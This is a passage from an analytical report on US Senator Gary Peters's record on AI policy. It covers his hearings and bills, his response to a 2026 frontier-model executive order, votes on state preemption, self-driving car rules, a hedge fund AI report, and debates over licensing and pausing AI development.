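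Reviewers can also trust the software too much. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified at the November hearing that doctors often don't know how to evaluate AI recommendations and may give them too much weight. A caseworker with a long queue of appeals could easily do the same. An agency that carefully reviews every refusal may also lose much of the time the software saved.

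In Peters's favor, the Idaho reviewers did help many people, and the alternative was a decade in court. His bill would have made the reviewer independent of the automated process, which should make reviewers less likely to defer to the score, especially if the agency hides it until they have decided. The cost of appeals also depends on how good the tool is. An agency whose reviewers overturn 60 percent of results should fix the formula, and the records the bill required would have helped the agency notice the problem.

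This is a good argument for having appeals, but not for relying on them to catch a bad system. Catching one requires testing before launch, which Peters included in the PREPARED for AI Act. Eppink wanted more than either bill offered, including a right to sue and a role for affected people in designing the system.

### The hearing on the philosophy of AI

On 8 November 2023, Peters discussed broader questions with Acemoglu, the constitutional lawyer Margaret Hu of William & Mary Law School, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh. The transcript is in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023).

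In his opening remarks, Peters compared AI to the industrial revolution, which brought mass production but also child labor and unsafe work. He credited trade unions and effective regulation with keeping industry in check in the 20th century. He said AI was different because it affects people's ability to understand ideas and create culture, and because the tools are biased like the humans who make them. He said that "piecemeal" policy and technological fixes would not be enough without a deeper examination of history, democracy and values. His own AI bills are mostly small and separate, and he had told the same hearing that he was proud of them, so he probably meant that such bills were necessary but insufficient.

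Peters then asked the witnesses whether they agreed with a view he attributed to "many influential people", that unfettered innovation will solve every problem and make everyone better off. Acemoglu "completely" disagreed. He said nobody had invented a better way to produce innovation than markets, but markets don't reliably point it in a useful direction. Hu objected that good ends don't justify every means in a constitutional democracy, and she wanted laws that anticipate harms instead of reacting to them. Vallor distinguished innovation, which needs only a market, from progress, which shows up in things like life expectancy and literacy.

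No witness defended the view that Peters had described, so it received little scrutiny at the hearing. The best evidence for it came from Acemoglu, who said that Europe's privacy law had backfired and may have helped large companies, since they can better afford to comply. Peters did not answer his own question directly, but his praise for unions and regulation leaves little doubt that he also disagreed with the view.

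Later Peters asked what single thing the government should do to make AI benefit everyone. Hu proposed amending the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to cover discrimination by AI. Vallor wanted penalties for companies that innovate irresponsibly, and perhaps capped liability for those that take care. Acemoglu suggested a federal agency, similar to the National Institutes of Health, to fund AI that helps workers and citizens.

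These proposals go well beyond the bills Peters has led. The closest he had come was seven weeks earlier, when he became an original cosponsor of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, a bill by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. According to AGORA, the bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments of automated decision systems. Companies would have to look for harm in advance, as Hu recommended.

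Ron Johnson doubted that Congress, which he called "this dysfunctional place", would find the right answers, and he thought a technology that learns is fundamentally harder to control than a vehicle or a nuclear plant. Vallor replied that the United States has 200 years of experience regulating dangerous technologies, and that oversight is why flying is now safer than driving. Acemoglu partly agreed with Johnson, saying that regulating AI is possible but much harder than regulating earlier technologies. Johnson's pessimism about Congress, at least, looks justified, because the Senate never voted on the TAG Act, for which he had recorded his support by proxy.

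### Workers and managers

Johnson expected AI to threaten college graduates most. Acemoglu wasn't sure, saying technologies expected to automate office work often end up replacing lower-paid jobs, and that displaced office workers then compete for the jobs of people with less education. He was speaking in 2023 about much weaker AI. He wanted AI that makes workers more capable, for example by helping an electrician diagnose a rare fault or showing a teacher which students are stuck.

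Peters also wants AI to assist workers, but his main workforce bill is about filling AI jobs. In 2025 he and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, reintroduced the AI and Critical Technology Workforce Framework Act. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define AI jobs and the knowledge and skills they require, as it already does for cybersecurity, according to his office's *Senator Peters Reintroduces Bipartisan Bill to Boost America’s AI Workforce Pipeline*. The institute would also tell Congress which other technologies need a similar framework, and would try to make the frameworks useful to people without traditional qualifications.

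A shared list of skills could help a community college design a course or an employer write a job advertisement, but it would do much less for a call center worker whose job disappears. Peters's announcement mentions no income support or retraining money for such workers, and it does not address how employers use AI to replace staff. The bill therefore responds more to a shortage of AI workers than to the job losses he warned about in March 2023.

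Peters and Braun introduced the AI Leadership Training Act in May 2023, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved it soon after the hearing that month. The bill would require the government's personnel office to train federal supervisors in what AI can do, its risks and its ethics, so that they could judge whether a tool suits their agency's work. Peters said the training would help them reduce harms "such as bias or discrimination", according to the committee's *Peters and Braun Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Artificial Intelligence Training Programs*.

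The IRS lacked the data to calculate audit rates by race, so a trained manager there might have asked for the rates but would still have needed a statistician to calculate them. Ho told the May hearing that getting technical talent into government was "the single biggest obstacle for effective regulation", according to MeriTalk's *Experts Feds Need Tech Talent to Get AI Regs Right*. Another witness, former White House AI official Lynne Parker, recommended chief AI officers and a council, both of which Peters included in the AI LEAD Act two months later.

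## National security threats and rules for AI companies

Most of Peters's AI bills deal with software that makes bad decisions, while his security warnings are more often about adversaries, usually China, having effective AI. By June 2026 he was also saying that powerful AI models already threatened national security, but he has said much less about what the companies building them should be required to do.

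### China and weapons

In July 2023 Peters told Bordelon that AI-driven weapons were "coming very quickly", that adversaries were developing them fast, and that federal purchasing was "simply not equipped to deal with fast-moving technology". He added that his plan to reform purchasing might cover more than AI.

This gives Peters a second reason to change how government buys AI. If a rival can put new software into its weapons within months while the Pentagon needs years to sign a contract, better American research will not help much in a war. But the safeguards Peters wants also take time. In his PREPARED for AI Act, he tried to provide both safeguards and speed through risk checks and quick trial contracts, but a $25 million limit is far too low for a major weapons system. The Armed Services committees also have the main responsibility for weapons purchases.

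Peters often discusses China in connection with cars. At a Commerce Committee hearing on 4 February 2026, he said that China was "investing heavily in dominating the autonomous vehicle market" (Office of Sen. Gary Peters, *Peters Calls for Commerce Committee to Take Bipartisan Action on Autonomous Vehicles*). At a later hearing that year, he said that the data car sensors collect would be "extremely dangerous in the wrong hands", and that he had pushed to keep Chinese vehicles out of the country (Office of Sen. Gary Peters, *At Senate Hearing, Peters Pushes for Harnessing Emerging Technology*). His concern about data may be valid, but he also had another reason to raise it, since a ban on Chinese cars would protect Michigan's carmakers from competition.

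### The statement of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) describes the process as a voluntary review of national security risks.

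Peters responded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's two-paragraph *Peters Statement on President Trump's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, saying that powerful models "are already presenting real risks and challenges to our national security". This was a change from March 2023, when he mostly described what AI might do. He did not say which models or risks he meant.

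Peters said the administration had "gutted key cybersecurity and technology offices" and fired thousands of experts, leaving it "completely unprepared" to carry out the order. His complaint is about the government's capacity rather than its legal power. Even with the legal authority to test a model, a government can learn little from the test if nobody on its staff knows how to design one.

In the second paragraph of his short press statement, Peters asked Congress and the executive branch to "get serious" about encouraging innovation while assuring the public that AI systems are safe. The only specific remedy he named was "stronger coordination" between technology companies, government, labor and other industries. He did not ask for mandatory testing or licensing (requiring companies to get government permission before building or releasing certain models), and he did not object to the order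 being voluntary. Reading "assuring" as a demand for compulsory tests would be generous, even though a review that companies can skip gives the public little assurance.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, viewed the order more favorably but wanted more from the companies. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the order "a step in the right direction" but says its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". He wanted to require companies to share models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new bioweapons, with the government and operators of critical infrastructure before release. He acknowledged that Anthropic, the company behind the Mythos model, had shown that responsible developers would cooperate without being forced, but he was concerned about the others.

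The two complaints are compatible. Gottheimer's compulsory review would need the experts whose dismissal Peters criticized, and those experts could do little about a company that refused to cooperate. Peters's statement addresses the loss of experts but not how to make companies cooperate.

Later events partly support Peters. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the administration had still not released the framework that the order called for. Lack of staff could explain the four-month delay, but so could lobbying, and the two Democratic senators in Gold's report were asking about industry influence. The government had also shown that it could act quickly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce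 Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. This doesn't refute Peters, because forcing a company to withdraw a model takes much less expertise than working out whether the model is dangerous.

Peters had questioned the administration's competence before, at a hearing on 10 September 2025 with Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. The Senate Commerce Committee published the transcript as *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Peters told Kratsios that the Social Security Administration's chief data officer had reported being forced to resign after warning that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, was endangering the data of over 300 million Americans. Peters asked why anyone should trust the administration's AI plan after that. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the case but that the administration took data protection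 very seriously.

Peters also asked why agencies, including the Pentagon, had bought Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that had produced racist and antisemitic content. Kratsios said an executive order required the government to buy "truth seeking and accurate" AI, but did not explain how Grok met that standard.

### The vote on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, Peters and 98 other senators voted to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists the 99 to 1 tally as record vote 363, with Thom Tillis, the cosponsor of Peters's purchasing bill, as the only senator opposed. OpenPolicyAI's *Gary Peters* lists Peters as voting yes but gives the wrong year.

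The moratorium was a form of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, but a vote against it does not show that a senator opposes all preemption. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee and had championed the moratorium, also voted to strike it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a cosponsor of the amendment, said the result would let senators work on "a new federal framework". A senator might have voted to strike the moratorium out of support for states' rights, because ten years was too long, or because Congress had no rules ready to replace the state rules it would block.

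Peters has proposed preemption himself. In 2017 he and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the AV START Act, a self-driving car bill that did not become law. It would have stopped states from passing laws on the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles, according to GovInfo's *AV START Act* (2017). States would have kept control of traffic laws, registration and licensing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune and Peters Introduce S. 1885, The AV START Act*. Peters could consistently support this bill and oppose the moratorium, because the bill would have overridden state law in one field that already had a federal safety regulator, while the moratorium would have covered AI in general without putting a federal regulator in the states' place.

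At the September 2025 hearing, Peters objected to discouraging state AI laws indirectly, through federal funding. The administration's AI Action Plan said that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but also that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Peters asked who would decide which laws were prudent. Kratsios said the agencies would, then said he deferred to their secretaries. Peters asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose money over its laws against AI sexual exploitation and political deepfakes. Kratsios replied that he had no control over agency budgets.

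Withholding money from a state leaves its law in force but penalizes the state for keeping it. Peters was right that the plan left the crucial decision to unnamed officials. But his examples were easy, since very few politicians would defend sexual deepfakes. He did not say whether he would also protect a state law that required frontier developers to test their models or publish safety plans.

### Federal rules for self-driving cars

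Self-driving cars are the private AI product that Peters has most clearly wanted Congress to regulate. At the February 2026 hearing he asked for a bipartisan federal framework in the next surface transportation bill, which sets policy and funding for roads and public transport. More than 100 Americans die on the roads every day, and Peters thinks self-driving cars could greatly reduce that number, but only if people trust them. He said people needed to know that regulators had "laid out clear rules of the road", and added that "it's up to Congress to do something".

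In this case Peters sees regulation partly as a way to help the industry. A manufacturer that knows what it must prove can plan a product to meet the requirement, and a cautious buyer has some reason to believe the product is safe. Peters has also tried to increase the regulator's capacity by securing $13.9 million for the automation safety office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. This is a more practical step than the general call for coordination in his June statement.

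Preemption came up again in this debate. Announcing the hearing, Cruz complained that a "patchwork" of state laws had slowed the adoption of self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*). The following week a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance a bill that would set federal rules and limit state and local authority. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, but still expected a bipartisan law eventually, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. Peters did not say in his announcement how much state authority he would now override. The best guide is his 2017 bill, which is nearly a decade old.

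### Hedge funds

In June 2024 the majority staff of Peters's committee published a report on how hedge funds use AI to make trading decisions. Peters had ordered the investigation, and six funds gave him information, including Citadel, Renaissance Technologies and Bridgewater. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024) found that several funds did not consider their systems AI, although the systems met the definition Congress had written into law. All six said that humans reviewed their systems and trades, but none had defined a specific point at which a human must step in.

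The staff worried that if many funds use similar software, their systems may react to the same signal in the same way and all sell at once, pushing prices down, which can trigger more selling. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones index briefly fell more than 9 percent and close to a trillion dollars in market value was lost within minutes, though the market closed down 3 percent. An automated trading program was one of the causes, but it was much simpler than modern AI, so the crash shows that this kind of failure is possible, not that AI makes it likely.

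The recommendations are the strongest evidence that Peters would accept binding rules for private companies. The staff wanted two existing regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to:

- set minimum standards for testing and human review
- make funds label their AI uses as high, intermediate or low risk, and report them
- require regular audits and records of trades that involved AI

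The report also urged Congress to write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI into law and extend it to independent regulators. Taken literally, this would have made permanent the order's requirement that some AI companies share safety data. The staff were probably thinking mainly of government agencies, because the measures they named were Peters's bills on chief AI officers and training for managers. By December 2024, Peters's own purchasing bill excluded independent regulators.

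Bryan Corbett, who leads the hedge fund trade association MFA, rejected the report as "partisan" and said it misrepresented how fund managers use AI. The report covers only six funds and offers little evidence that their AI has harmed anyone, but its findings about unclear definitions and thin disclosure don't depend on such evidence. Staff wrote the report, rather than Peters himself. The funds were also already under federal supervision, so supporting audits for them is a smaller step than supporting a new regulator for companies like OpenAI.

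### AI's danger to humanity

In 2023, Politico's Bordelon paraphrased Peters as wanting his committee to examine how agencies could limit AI's potential "to undermine or destroy civilization". Peters himself said he planned to bring in philosophers to discuss "broader issues related to AI's potential impact on humanity". That phrase could include extinction, but it could equally mean the effects on work and culture, which took up much more of his hearing that November than extinction did.

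Some evidence suggests the paraphrase was fair. In 2022 Peters and Rob Portman introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law as part of that year's defense bill. It directs the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats that could set back or end human civilization, including those from emerging technologies. So Peters was willing to have the government study the worst cases, but he does not appear to have said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity or escape human control. Assessing these threats also does not restrict what companies can do.

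### Should government approve AI models?

Several of Peters's colleagues would have gone further. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to test models before release and report serious incidents. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower system, in which developers would need a license to release only the largest frontier models. The license review would consider only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers.

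The case for licensing is that some mistakes can't be reversed. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it, and it makes money from the release while other people bear much of the risk. The main difficulty is that the licensing office must know which abilities are dangerous. If it doesn't, it could delay harmless models and still approve dangerous ones.

Cruz thinks such new rules would help China win. At the September 2025 hearing he argued that the country that leads in AI will decide which values the technology spreads, and that a Chinese lead could produce an order "built on surveillance and coercion". He also argued that courts already apply consumer protection, negligence and copyright law to AI, so "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". His Sandbox Act would let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal rules that obstruct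 them, under written agreements to limit risks to health and consumers.

Cruz's argument works well for fraud or a defective product, where a court can order compensation and the threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to be careful. It is much weaker for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because no company could pay for the damage.

Peters has supported legal duties for companies, such as the impact assessments in Ron Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act. These duties require a company to check its own system, but not to get permission before selling it. Peters has no recorded position on licensing frontier models.

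### One regulator or many?

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a new body. Romney's group left open whether to use a new agency, an existing one or a council to coordinate several. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go furthest, creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Cruz would rely mostly on existing law.

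In practice, Peters has always turned to existing regulators, though he has not formally rejected a central one. His staff looked to the SEC and CFTC to oversee trading software, and he wants federal car regulators to handle self-driving vehicles. This makes sense when the harm falls within one field, since a car regulator knows what makes a car dangerous. It works less well for a general-purpose model that can write trading software, find security flaws and explain virology. Each regulator would see only part of what the model could do, and nobody would clearly be responsible for deciding whether it was safe to release. In calling for coordination, Peters recognizes this problem but does not say who would make the final decision.

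### Should development stop?

Sanders and Casar's bill, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to Reason, it would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems.

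Elissa Slotkin, Michigan's other senator, called in December for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reported that she also wants a joint committee of Congress on AI safety, modeled on the one created in 1946 to oversee nuclear energy. Her own summary of the plan, *Now is the moment for action* (Slotkin, 2026), said that government "needs to get its house in order", which is close to Peters's complaint in June, though her remedy is far more drastic.

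A pause would give researchers and regulators time to catch up with the technology, but China might carry on. Slotkin's chip ban would slow Chinese developers too, though it wouldn't stop them. In September, Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate an agreement with China on testing and human control of frontier models, with technology to verify compliance (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). Such an agreement could make a pause safer, but only if each side could detect cheating.

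Peters has no recorded position on the Sanders–Casar ban or Slotkin's pause. His emphasis on innovation and staying ahead of China suggests he would be reluctant to support a pause by the United States alone. But he said that models threatened national security before either proposal appeared, so he may have changed his mind since.

Coverage of his last months in office doesn't settle the question. CBS News' *Michigan Sen. Gary Peters says he's "filled with a tremendous sense of gratitude"* (2026) summarizes his 2 December farewell speech as expressing thanks and confidence in Michigan's next senators. The topics listed for *Senator Gary Peters' Exit Interview* (Staes, 2026) include veterans, the Great Lakes, Chinese competition in the car industry and Congress's habit of handing power to the White House, but not AI. Slotkin announced her plan on 7 December, the day the interview came out,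 so Peters had little chance to respond to it there.
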